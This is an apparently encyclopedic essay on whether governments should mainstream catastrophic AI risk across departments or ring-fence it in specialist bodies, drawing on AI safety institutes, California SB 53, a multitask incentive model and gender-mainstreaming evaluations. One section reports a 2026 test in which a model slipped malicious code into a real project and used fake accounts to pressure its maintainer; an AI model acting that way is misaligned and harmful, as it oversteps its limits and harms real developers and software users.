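# Mainstreaming versus Ring-Fencing Catastrophic AI Risk in Governance Institutions

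## What mainstreaming and ring-fencing mean

Mainstreaming and ring-fencing are two ways of organising a government, or an international body such as the United Nations, around a goal that no single ministry is responsible for, like gender equality or limiting climate change. Under mainstreaming, every department pursues the goal as part of its ordinary work. Under ring-fencing, the goal gets its own protection, usually a specialist body, often with its own budget and legal mandate. Governments now face the same choice over catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, damage on a comparable scale or loss of human control. They could also combine the two approaches.

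Britain has examples of both arrangements. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, the government promised to look at strengthening its planned cyber-security regime so that hospitals and utilities are better protected against AI, including AI systems that evade human oversight. The details are still open. If the plan goes through, it would be a case of mainstreaming, because hospital managers and water companies would have to consider runaway AI alongside ransomware, and officials who have never worked on AI would have to include it in their checks. The same press release reported that scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) were testing the latest generation of AI models. The UK institute is an example of ring-fencing, because its technical staff, who number over 100 by its own count,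 work only on the risks of advanced AI.

### Mainstreaming

The standard definition of mainstreaming comes from gender policy. *Mainstreaming the gender perspective into all policies and programmes* (1997), a set of agreed conclusions from the UN Economic and Social Council addressed to the whole UN system, defines it as "assessing the implications for women and men of any planned action", including laws and programmes, in all areas and at all levels. The concerns of both sexes must then shape how officials design, carry out, monitor and evaluate policies. The Council named gender equality as the ultimate goal and mainstreaming as the strategy, so an organisation can mainstream diligently and still not achieve equality.

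Mainstreaming can be applied to goals other than gender equality. Before a department acts, it asks how the action affects the goal, and it does this for all its work, including projects that look irrelevant. The Council insisted that officials should not assume an issue is gender-neutral. Under the same rule for AI, an agriculture ministry buying an autonomous irrigation system could not assume that AI safety was another department's responsibility. It would have to check, though it might well conclude that the risk is negligible. Political scientists study the same idea under the name of policy integration. *The challenges in integrating horizontal perspectives in sectoral policy evaluation* (Sjöö and Callerstig, 2023) describes it as a strategy of distributing a problem across policy sectors instead of assigning it to one.

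Mainstreaming differs from coordination, though the two often occur together. Departments coordinate when they share information, divide responsibilities and keep their rules from conflicting, and they can do all of this without taking on a new goal. If ten ministries send delegates to a monthly committee on AI, but the health ministry goes on licensing laboratories and buying software exactly as before, it is coordinating without mainstreaming. Ministries can also mainstream without coordinating, for example if each writes a serious assessment of AI risk but they use incompatible standards for what counts as serious. The Council wanted both, so it asked an inter-agency committee to find core indicators for all departments to use and placed the duty to mainstream on every UN entity.

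Mainstreaming is harder than ring-fencing to tell apart from having no policy. If a government mainstreams a goal without keeping a specialist body, its organisation chart looks the same as it would with no policy. The difference lies in what happens to a department that ignores the goal. The Council asked for "institutional directives rather than discretionary guidelines", for senior managers to answer for results, for constant monitoring, and for extra staff and money if needed. Without these measures, a declaration that everyone is responsible has no force. A fair test is to ask who would notice, and how soon, if a ministry did nothing about the goal for a year.

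The Council also stated that mainstreaming does not "substitute for gender units or focal points". Focal points are officials in ordinary departments who handle gender issues there. The Council wanted these specialists to have more seniority, more resources and a place in policy-making, and it assigned them to build tools, advise other staff and help monitor progress. The founding text therefore combines a dedicated unit with duties on every department, which is now known as the twin-track approach. But "mainstreaming" can also mean replacing the specialists with the general duty. An objection to that version may not apply to the twin-track one, so arguments about mainstreaming easily go wrong when the two sides mean different versions.

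Britain has taken a mainstreaming approach to AI regulation, relying on existing regulators to cover AI in their own fields. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that Greg Clark, then chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, thought this was the right approach. But he worried that the regulators had too little money compared with the big AI developers, and that some might lack the legal powers they needed.

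### Ring-fencing and its five parts

The term "ring-fencing" comes from finance, where ring-fenced money may be spent on only one purpose. Ring-fencing a goal covers more than money. A government can give a goal five separate things of its own, and it can give some without the others.

| Part | What the body has | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Staff whose main job is the goal | Staff turn to whatever is more urgent |
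| Mandate | A written task, with any powers that go with it | A new minister redefines the job |
| Money | A budget that other teams cannot spend | Managers use the funds to cover a shortfall elsewhere |
| Reporting line | A head who answers directly to a minister, a board or parliament | A superior with a competing goal filters what goes up |
| Duty to publish | An obligation to release findings at set times | Unwelcome findings stay internal, and outsiders do not learn that the work has stopped |

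Each part can also be stronger or weaker. For example, a mandate set in statute is harder to change than one set in a minister's letter, because parliament must vote to change the statute, while a minister can issue a new letter.

A trade ministry might set up an Office for Advanced AI Hazards with twelve staff and a written mandate. Its salaries come out of the ministry's general innovation budget, its head reports to the director for industrial growth, and its findings circulate as internal memos. This arrangement includes a unit and a mandate but none of the other three parts. If the office found that a product the ministry was promoting was dangerous, it would report this first to the person promoting the product.

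A country with no such office might instead have a law that requires its civil protection agency to publish an assessment of catastrophic AI risk every March and sets aside money that the agency may spend only on this work. Flood and earthquake specialists write the assessment, spending six weeks a year on it and reporting through their usual chain of command. The goal has a mandate, money and a duty to publish, but no dedicated unit or separate reporting line. The assessment will appear every March whether or not ministers like it, but this arrangement doesn't guarantee its quality.

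Both countries could truthfully claim to have ring-fenced AI risk, so the claim is less informative than knowing which of the five parts a body has and how secure they are.

### Isolation and policy evaporation

A dedicated unit typically fails through isolation. It keeps its goal but has no influence on the decisions, budgets and allies it needs. This was an early complaint in gender policy. The first World Conference on Women, in 1975, called on governments to create national offices for the advancement of women, and by 1985 some 127 countries had one. *The Role of National Mechanisms in Promoting Gender Equality* (Jahan 2005), a background paper for the UN, described the early offices as isolated structures inside the bureaucracy that ran separate projects. Many had too few staff, too little money and unclear mandates, and governments kept moving them around the state. By 1995 a consensus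 was growing that these offices should leave projects to other departments and prompt those departments to act. Mainstreaming was therefore in part a remedy for isolation.

Isolation is easy to miss from outside because the unit looks busy issuing reports, hosting conferences and answering letters. The evidence is in other people's files, which record decisions that ignore its advice, drafts that reach it after ministers have settled the matter, and meetings at which it has no seat. The best sign for an outsider to look for is a line department (an ordinary ministry or agency with its own policy field, budget and powers, such as health or defence) that changed a decision in the past year because of something the unit told it.

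Mainstreaming is prone to policy evaporation, in which a stated goal fades between the policy paper and the budgets, staff time and projects meant to carry it out. The image comes from *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot* (Longwe, 1997), which compares an international development agency to a pot in which gender policies boil away because they threaten the agency's own patriarchal traditions and would upset its cosy relations with the governments that receive its aid. The term is also useful when a goal fades for more ordinary reasons, without anyone opposing it.

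In 2015 the Swedish government told an agency that evaluates business and innovation policy to make its evaluations contribute to the country's gender equality goals. The only firm instruction was to present an implementation plan, which the agency did. Sjöö and Callerstig then interviewed 17 members of staff. By their own account, none had substantial experience of gender analysis, and none believed that the ministry they worked for was interested. One manager concluded that "it is up to us to prioritize between this and our core mission". Most of the evaluators thought that business policy should remain the agency's chief concern. The study illustrates how a mainstreamed goal can lose out to an agency's core mission, but it doesn't show how common this is, since it covers a single agency, where one of the two researchers was an employee.

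Policy evaporation, in which a commitment fades before it is put into practice, can look like success for a long time. The policy is still on the website, no minister has spoken against it, and the annual report has a paragraph about it. Outsiders can find the gap between policy and practice only by comparing the policy paper with the budget, job descriptions and list of projects, which many organisations do not publish in enough detail.

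### Catastrophic AI risk

Nobody can tell whether a goal has evaporated without knowing where the goal begins and ends. "Mass death, damage on a comparable scale or loss of human control" is clear enough for discussion, but a law needs something sharper. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which obliges developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices and report incidents, contains a definition with numbers in it. It applies to "frontier models", which are broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute, through a single incident, to one of two outcomes:

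- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The legislature left out harm from information already available in much the same form from other sources, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

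This definition is wider than the everyday idea of catastrophe in one respect and narrower in several others. It includes an incident that causes fifty-one serious injuries, which is the scale of a bad train crash. It excludes two thousand separate AI-run frauds of a million dollars each, although together they cost twice the threshold, because no single incident is large enough. California counts loss of control only as a cause of death, injury or damage, whereas many people who worry about AI would call it a catastrophe in itself. The federal exemption also removes lawful military use, which some would rank among the most serious risks.

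A precise definition matters especially for mainstreaming, because an official with a dozen other duties needs a rule where a specialist could use judgement about what is catastrophic. California gave the work to existing agencies, much as in the hypothetical case of the civil protection agency. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for reports of critical safety incidents, review them and, from January 2027, report on them every year to the legislature and the governor. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. That review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless lawmakers change them.

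Britain has no such line in law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The first is that the framework does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds.

### AI safety institutes

Governments usually ring-fence catastrophic AI risk by setting up an AI safety institute, a body of mostly technical staff that tests advanced models, does research and advises policymakers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, traced the model to Britain, which formed a first wave with the United States and Japan. By November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted similar organisations in ten other countries. Testing is the institutes' main work. The UK institute's staff have examined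 whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, give users expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that they could turn to harm, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. They have also examined how easily users can get round the models' safeguards. Institutes also help to write technical standards and exchange methods.

An institute usually cannot license or forbid a model. Araujo and colleagues listed the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the first wave, and they saw advantages in it. A small expert body with few administrative duties can keep pace with a fast-moving field and stay clear of some political fights. They also thought that sectoral agencies were better placed to handle AI's effects in their own fields, which left the institute with the narrower problem of the most advanced models. In terms of the five parts, an institute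 normally has a unit and a mandate, but the mandate sets a task and grants hardly any powers.

That design weakens the institutes' access to models. Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies let institutes test their models partly because refusing might bring tougher rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the UK institute depends on the goodwill of the leading AI companies because it cannot compel them to share models. The Commons committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about whether it is safe. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which regulates the European AI market as well as evaluating models.

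## Why a duty shared by everyone is often neglected

A government that could tell its existing departments to deal with catastrophic AI risk needs a reason to pay for a separate institute. The usual reason is that the departments would neglect the job. This need not involve bad faith, because the argument rests on how people with several jobs divide their time:

1. Officials have several tasks and limited time.
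2. They put most of their effort into the tasks that their superiors can measure and reward.
3. Preventing a rare catastrophe is hard to measure, and it has few constituents, meaning people who press for it and notice when nobody does it.
4. If every department shares the duty to prevent one, the duty will therefore get little effort from any of them.

These steps would apply to pandemics or solar storms as much as to AI. Some are better supported than others, and the conclusion needs an extra assumption that its supporters often leave out.

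### Several tasks and unequal rewards

A department can divide tasks among its staff, so the fact that individual officials have several tasks may prove little about whether the department will neglect a risk. A health ministry can assign two people to work on AI-designed pathogens while thousands of others run hospitals. But those two people are then a dedicated unit, whatever the ministry calls them, and a weakly protected one, because they share a budget and a boss with the hospitals. Anyone who makes this argument therefore accepts that somebody must have the risk as their main job, and the remaining question is how much protection those people need.

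A dedicated unit, such as an AI institute, would have several tasks too. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a law article on US federal agencies, points out that Congress requires every agency to consider the environment, cut paperwork and answer freedom of information requests. Biber thought these duties would clash with an agency's main work much less than a second, opposed mission would.

A harder objection to the claim that effort goes to what superiors measure and reward is that most officials draw fixed salaries and have no bonus to earn. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), the economics paper behind much of this argument, assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. Within that limit, an employee on a fixed wage is willing to divide their time however the employer prefers. Taken literally, this means a minister could get officials to spend time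 on a shared duty just by asking.

The best reply, in Biber's article, is that governments give agencies other incentives. Legislators can summon agency heads to unpleasant hearings or cut their budgets, and presidents can dismiss their political appointees. Dedicated staff don't solve the problem either, because agencies that can't match private pay often recruit people who believe in one core mission and may see any other goal as a distraction. The Swedish evaluators put business policy ahead of gender equality without being offered a bonus for it. So the premise holds in a broader form, with effort depending on career rewards and professional loyalties as well as measurement.

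### Who rewards prevention

In most years no catastrophe happens, whether officials work to prevent one or neglect the task. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and good preventive work would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% if officials do the work and 90% if they don't. A minister can therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the officials did their job well.

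Officials can measure intermediate indicators, such as whether a test took place or a safeguard held. This helps, but a ministry can run a bad test on schedule, and it takes an expert to tell a bad test from a good one. Ministries without such experts will tend to count the tests instead of judging their quality.

Most of the evidence about constituents comes from natural disasters in the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. It also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. If voters don't reward preparedness even at that return, politicians have little reason to fund it.

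Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly whether they preferred disaster prevention or relief, which the election study had not done. They surveyed 2,932 American adults and ran a second survey in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. A majority still wanted more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and support persisted after respondents considered arguments for relief. The researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

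Gilens and colleagues suggested that politicians get so few votes for prevention because voters rarely hear about it, whereas they hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy event. They also cited evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers a different explanation, using a model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In the model, even fully rational voters who are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention re-elect them at very high rates.

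Many people want prevention, at least for American disasters, but few can see whether an official is working on it, so officials are never rewarded for it. That is enough to explain why a shared duty is neglected. If the problem is missing information, a duty to publish what officials do about prevention might achieve much of what a separate unit would.

### The multitask model

Even if all these premises hold, it does not follow that a shared duty gets little effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps explain why. In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker and can observe each only through an imperfect measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. A high rate on a badly measured task makes pay depend more on luck, and because the worker dislikes risk, the employer must pay more to compensate.

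In the simplest case, where the tasks don't affect each other, the best reward rate for a task is B/(1 + rcσ²). B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. A task worth 1 that the employer can measure perfectly gets a rate of 1. If preventing catastrophe is worth 3 but rcσ² is 4, its rate is 3/5 = 0.6. So a sensible employer can attach a smaller reward to the more valuable task because it is hard to measure.

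Now give an official both tasks, with effort e1 on visible work, such as processing licences, and effort e2 on catastrophic risk. In government the "rates" stand for praise, promotion and budget as well as pay. Let the cost of effort to the official be

(e1² + e2²)/2 + γe1e2

The number γ (gamma) records how the tasks interact. If it is positive, work on one makes the other more tiring, so they compete. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The official increases each effort until the last bit costs as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

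- e1 + γe2 = 1
- e2 + γe1 = 0.6

The solution is e1 = (1 − 0.6γ)/(1 − γ²) and e2 = (0.6 − γ)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.5, the official puts 0.7/0.75 = 0.93 into licences and 0.1/0.75 = 0.13 into catastrophic risk. The reward for risk work is 60% of the reward for licences, but the official puts only a seventh as much effort into it. Two such generalists together produce 1.87 on licences and 0.27 on risk. If the ministry instead gives each official one task, the interaction disappears and each works until effort equals the reward, which produces 1 on licences and 0.6 on risk.

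| Arrangement | Visible work | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two generalists, tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | 1.87 | 0.27 |
| Two generalists, tasks independent (γ = 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Two generalists, tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) | 3.47 | 2.93 |

Generalists outperform specialists on both tasks when the tasks help each other or are independent. The result for independent tasks slightly favours generalists, because it assumes that a day spent on licences leaves an official no more tired for risk work. Specialists do more about catastrophic risk only when γ is above one third, and generalists do nothing about it once γ reaches 0.6.

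With γ = 0.5, splitting the jobs between specialists adds 0.33 units of risk work but loses 0.87 units of visible work. Leaving aside the burden of effort on the officials, the split is worthwhile only if a unit of risk work is worth more than 2.6 units of visible work. A government could reasonably value work to prevent mass death that highly, but the model doesn't establish that value.

A ministry can also change the rewards without changing the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom stressed that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. In the example with γ = 0.5, cutting the reward for licences from 1 to 0.6 makes the two generalists produce 0.8 of each, which is more risk work than the specialists manage. Raising that reward to 1.2 instead reduces their risk work to zero. A campaign to speed up licensing could therefore cause policy evaporation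 without anyone deciding to drop the goal.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They found that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task, and should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. This is close to a proof that dedicated units are right, but that version of the model makes the strong assumption that all tasks draw on a single stock of attention, which corresponds to γ = 1 in the example. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that this rules out tasks that help each other, and that employers can't always separate tasks such as output and quality. They called the analysis "merely a first pass".

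The case for a dedicated unit therefore depends on whether the tasks compete, which may differ between departments. A bank supervisor who already inspects banks' computer systems can easily add questions about what a rogue AI agent could do inside them. A trade official who is courting an AI company makes that job harder by probing the company's AI systems for dangers. In the model, the answer depends on whether one task makes the other easier for the official, but many claims that safety and growth go together show only that both benefit the public. Business research suggests a similar rule. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, companies with two purposes should integrate them when one activity serves both.

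### Which goals lose in agencies with several goals

Biber applied this reasoning to American public agencies and concluded that they will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without laziness or capture by industry.

His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect timber and water supplies. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish, and a 1976 law added more explicit duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. Congress had mainstreamed conservation into a logging agency, yet logging in the national forests kept rising, reaching historic highs in the 1980s. The Service judged its staff by timber quotas, while its planning rules set vaguer standards for most other goals. In the 1950s, more than 90% of its professional employees were foresters,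 whose training centred on timber. When biologists raised concerns in the 1970s about the effect of logging on the spotted owl, the Service was slow to gather information.

Biber gave several reasons why agencies often won't solve this themselves by tracking the neglected goals better. Some goals, like scenic beauty, are too subjective to measure, and others cost too much to track. One researcher estimated in the 1980s that following a single bird species in a single national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. An agency attached to its old mission also has little desire to measure its neglected goals. The Forest Service did change in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it hired people from other professions. Many observers also credited lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act.

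Perhaps, though, the Service was doing what politicians wanted, since congressional appropriations committees and the Reagan administration both pressed for more timber. Biber replied that Congress as a whole never withdrew the other goals, and that the subcommittees funding the Service had disproportionately many members from timber districts. He also saw the staff's own outlook as a separate cause. Both explanations are probably partly right, but a single case can't show how much each contributed. The difference matters because a dedicated unit would be a good remedy if the problem is a one-sided staff, but a poor one if politicians want the visible goal to win.

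In a later study, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that regulators with substantial other functions performed worse than those without. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) attributes the worse performance largely to agencies whose programmes require them to both support and restrain the same people or companies. A ministry that both promotes and polices AI companies would fit this description. Staff at such agencies are less sure how their work relates to the agency's priorities. These comparisons measure agencies' overall performance, so they more directly support Biber's claim that conflicting goals do damage than his claim about which goals get neglected.

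Research on agencies with competing goals gives less support to splitting them than one might expect. Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from offshore oil and gas while also promoting and regulating drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many blamed this mixture, and the Interior Department divided the agency's functions among three successors. Carrigan accepted that the goals conflicted, but the work behind conflicting goals can still need close coordination, and political and public preferences also shape an agency's priorities. Combining functions can therefore be better than dividing them. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reaches the same result with a formal model and adds that coordination becomes more important precisely when confusion about priorities does the most harm. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency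 Performance* warns practitioners that ranking goals or separating them inside an agency can lead to neglect or coordination failures.

Congress has split agencies several times, including the Atomic Energy Commission and, in 2002, the immigration service. Biber thought that splitting has limited use, because some goals have to be weighed in the same decision. He wrote that it would be "just plain silly" to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land to four agencies. They would need a fifth to coordinate them, and that agency would face all the original conflicts. Only some AI work can be separated in this way. A team can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without running a hospital, but it can't decide from outside how a hospital should use the model.

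### Whether the incidents of 2026 make the risk visible

Much of this argument assumes that nobody sees the risk until it is too late. That became harder to believe in July 2026, when Mythos 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI 2026) reported that the model had attempted a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but it gave officials a documented case of an AI system going beyond its limits, a risk they could previously dismiss as speculation.

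Polls from that autumn show that the American public is worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the research centre AP-NORC, reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. It is hard to argue that a goal with this much support has few constituents.

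Suppose that, in the multitask example, public concern raises the reward for risk work from 0.6 to 0.8, with γ still at 0.5. The two generalists now produce 0.8 units of risk work in total, the same as the specialists, and 1.6 units of visible work, compared with the specialists' 1. At rewards between 0.8 and 1.25, the generalists do better on both tasks. An official who thinks the incidents have permanently changed what ministers reward therefore has a good argument for mainstreaming.

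General concern about AI probably does not yet reward departments for preventing catastrophe. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, but they still ranked AI behind inflation and the economy. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A department that wanted to satisfy the public could work on fraud and jobs and leave loss of control for later. The multitask problem would then recur within AI policy, as work on visible harms crowded out work on rare ones.

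Research on natural disasters also suggests that frightening events may not be enough to build support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. If AI is similar, an incident will change little unless someone explains what prevention would have done.

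Attention also fades, and generalists respond more than specialists when it does. If the reward in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the generalists' work on catastrophic risk falls by two thirds, from 0.8 to 0.27, while the specialists' falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. A government that expects public concern to come and go might therefore prefer specialists even if generalists do just as well when concern is highest.

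The July incident is also hard to use as evidence for doing without specialists, since a specialist institute's own tests revealed it. The incident reflects partly badly on the institute, because the model reached real people from inside its test. Ordinary departments could learn of incidents in other ways, such as through the reports that California's law requires from developers. But if superiors start judging officials or companies by the number of incidents, underreporting incidents will be easier than preventing them.

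## What happened when gender equality was mainstreamed

Gender equality has one of the longest records of any mainstreamed goal, so it is a good test of whether shared duties get neglected. Most of the evidence comes from aid agencies, whose evaluation offices reviewed how their gender policies had fared after a decade or more.

### Women's offices before 1995

In the 1970s and 1980s, while governments were opening national women's offices, aid agencies were opening "women in development" units. Their premise was that planners had ignored women as an economic resource, so their job was to bring women into development projects, often through small loans, schooling or new technology.

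*Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a review of evaluations for the African Development Bank, quotes a 1981 description of the women's office at USAID, the US government's aid agency. The office had to integrate women into the work of the entire agency on a programme budget of about a million dollars a year or less. It had no technical assistance or project money to offer, so it could only urge others to act. It depended on field missions for information, but they resisted the policy and had become skilled at complying with it on paper.

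The Netherlands put in more effort and got a similar result. From 1987 its programme included posting specialists to embassies, training policymakers and writing plans for sectors and countries. In 1991 evaluators found that officials in the ministry and the embassies mostly knew the plans but didn't use them, while project staff usually didn't know they existed.

Most income-generating schemes for women were ineffective, and projects to raise women's output often added to their workload. Mainstreaming was meant to move gender out of what the legal scholar Hilary Charlesworth, quoted by Risby and Todd, called a "marginalized, peripheral backwater of specialist women's institutions". The UN's 1985 women's conference in Nairobi first applied mainstreaming to gender. After the 1995 conference in Beijing, almost every aid agency and most governments adopted it.

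When agencies moved work on gender equality from separate units to a shared duty, they also changed its goal. The older units tried to get women a fair share of the benefits of development, and they could count how many women took part. The newer approach, "gender and development", aimed to change the balance of power between men and women, a more ambitious but vaguer goal that is much harder to measure and more likely to provoke resistance. If results got worse after 1995, either change could be the reason.

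### What the evaluators examined

Risby and Todd started with about 100 evaluations and kept 26, dating from 1990 to 2010, that looked at gender or women across a whole organisation or theme. They excluded agencies' reviews of themselves, which they considered insufficiently independent. They coded each evaluation for four conditions that mainstreaming needs to succeed: committed leaders, enough money and staff, usable procedures, and incentives with accountability.

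They concluded that mainstreaming had not made gender "everyone's business". Agencies typically adopted a policy and produced action plans, toolkits and checklists, but used them only briefly before letting them lapse.

| What the evaluators reported | Evaluations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Leadership affected how well mainstreaming worked | 26 |
| Staff made too little use of gender analysis | 22 |
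| Incentives were important | 20 |
| Competing priorities pushed gender aside | 16 |

Risby and Todd had also planned to document what the policies achieved for gender equality, but scaled this back because agencies had recorded so little. Their review is therefore strong evidence about what happened inside the agencies but weak evidence about what happened to women in the countries receiving aid. They didn't formally assess the quality of the 26 evaluations, though they noted how much fieldwork each involved.

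A year later, the Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Gender Equality and Development Evaluation Units* (2012) compared 11 evaluations on behalf of the development banks' evaluation departments. It concluded, much as Risby and Todd had, that mainstreaming had in general not been very successful in delivering results and that the agencies had made no serious effort to implement it. This is mostly not independent confirmation, because one of the 11 was Risby and Todd's own review, and seven of the other ten covered agencies whose evaluations that review had already used.

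The Evaluation Cooperation Group did find that agencies had made important contributions in education and in bringing women into economic activities. They had done much less for reproductive health, women's voice in decisions or a fairer division of housework.

### How the policies faded

Senior managers' commitment peaked around the Beijing conference and had waned in most agencies by the end of the 1990s. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, began with what its evaluators called "extraordinary corporate leadership". Staff and partners later described a long period when little was said on the subject, and many took the closing of the agency's gender unit as a sign that gender mattered less.

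Gender was a stated priority at Norad, Norway's aid agency, in 1997. By the mid-2000s it had almost disappeared behind newer priorities such as corruption, HIV and the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2015. Evaluators concluded that Norad's gender action plan had "died a quiet death". They couldn't find it in the agency's archive and knew about it only from a former gender adviser.

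The new priorities mattered because staff were already overloaded. A Swiss evaluation summed up a common view as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." The multitask argument holds that a shared duty competes with a department's core work. Mainstreamed goals also compete with each other, because each adds its own guidelines and training and nobody removes the old ones. A goal might therefore do worse as one of ten mainstreamed duties than as the only one.

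Institutions rarely matched their gender policies with money. The European Commission's evaluators reported in 2003 that its main source of funding for gender mainstreaming had shrunk just when its programme of action was due to start. Many agencies had no budget line for gender, so they couldn't say what they spent on it. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) tagged its projects by how much they concerned gender equality. But officials based the tags mainly on a project's design, so the tags recorded what they intended to do. They also applied the tags inconsistently. General budget support to Uganda got the highest tag and support to Ethiopia a lower one, while more than 80% of general budget support had no tag.

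Agencies also gave the work to a small number of people with little influence. In May 2009 the World Bank had 16 staff formally assigned to gender and 267 to the environment. At the UN Development Programme, evaluators reported in 2006 that the gender focal points were often the most junior staff, without a job description or a clear idea of their role. Under its policy, the Asian Development Bank expected to have four gender specialists, but it had only two from 2005 to 2008 and trained far fewer of its other staff than planned.

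DFID went furthest in relying on the shared duty. It never built up a corps of gender specialists and instead added gender to the work of its social development advisers, who tended to concentrate on poverty. It also merged gender training into other courses, after which the training effectively stopped. When evaluators visited three country offices, no one could remember having had any. All staff were in principle responsible for gender equality, but the evaluators found that DFID held nobody to account for it and warned that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility".

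Evaluators for Sweden's aid agency, Sida, found in 2002 that embassy staff regarded gender as the focal points' job because the focal points knew a great deal about it. Eight years later, focal points were still struggling to influence other staff. Appointing a specialist without authority can make a shared duty less likely to be met, because other staff leave it to the specialist.

Officials had little incentive to take gender seriously. Of the 94 people evaluators interviewed at UNICEF who weren't gender focal points, only two had gender equality among their key assignments. In Kenya, trainers on a Swedish-funded programme said that sessions on issues like gender were often an eye-opener for district engineers, all of them men. But the trainers thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to champion the issue, because their superiors would judge them on the quality of the roads.

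These cases are direct evidence for the premise that officials put their effort where superiors reward it. The World Bank's experience suggests that the missing rewards were a choice. Its evaluators observed in 2005 that the bank's safeguard policies, which are meant to stop projects doing harm, came with reviews at several stages of a project's preparation, while there was nothing comparable for gender. Evaluators criticised the lack of incentives and follow-up in 1995 and were still criticising it in 2010.

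Risby and Todd advised caution about concluding that better incentives would have fixed the problem. No agency had a coherent incentive system to study, so claims about the effects of one were "almost entirely hypothetical". The evaluators had strong evidence about what was missing, but much less about what would happen if an agency supplied it.

The last gap was in data on gender. Canada's aid agency required gender analysis throughout its work, but evaluators found none in 23% of projects and analysis that fell short of the policy in another 67%, so only about one project in ten met it. Norad reviewed 63 of its own evaluations and found that 38 never mentioned gender. Risby and Todd described a vicious circle in which agencies that don't monitor gender have no results to show, and staff who see no results lose interest in the subject.

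### Where mainstreaming did better

Mainstreaming did best in education and health, where staff could see how attention to women improved their projects and had figures, such as school enrolment, to prove it. The multitask model predicts this, since the shared duty was measurable and helped with the main job. Similarly, the Evaluation Cooperation Group found that in four agencies, money and staffing were not a constraint once programme staff were convinced that gender analysis was useful.

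Agencies mostly failed to carry these successes into fields like infrastructure. Their gender work ended up concentrated in a few sectors, which is close to the opposite of mainstreaming. One option Risby and Todd suggested was to focus openly on the sectors where gender work had taken hold and expand from there.

Risby and Todd credited only one agency, Australia's aid agency AusAID, with properly linking gender plans to accountability. Staff had used its first action plan, from 2001, unevenly. A new plan in 2008 made monitoring and annual reviews compulsory. AusAID also made senior and middle managers directly responsible for results, and it increased its gender specialists from one to six, including one at director level.

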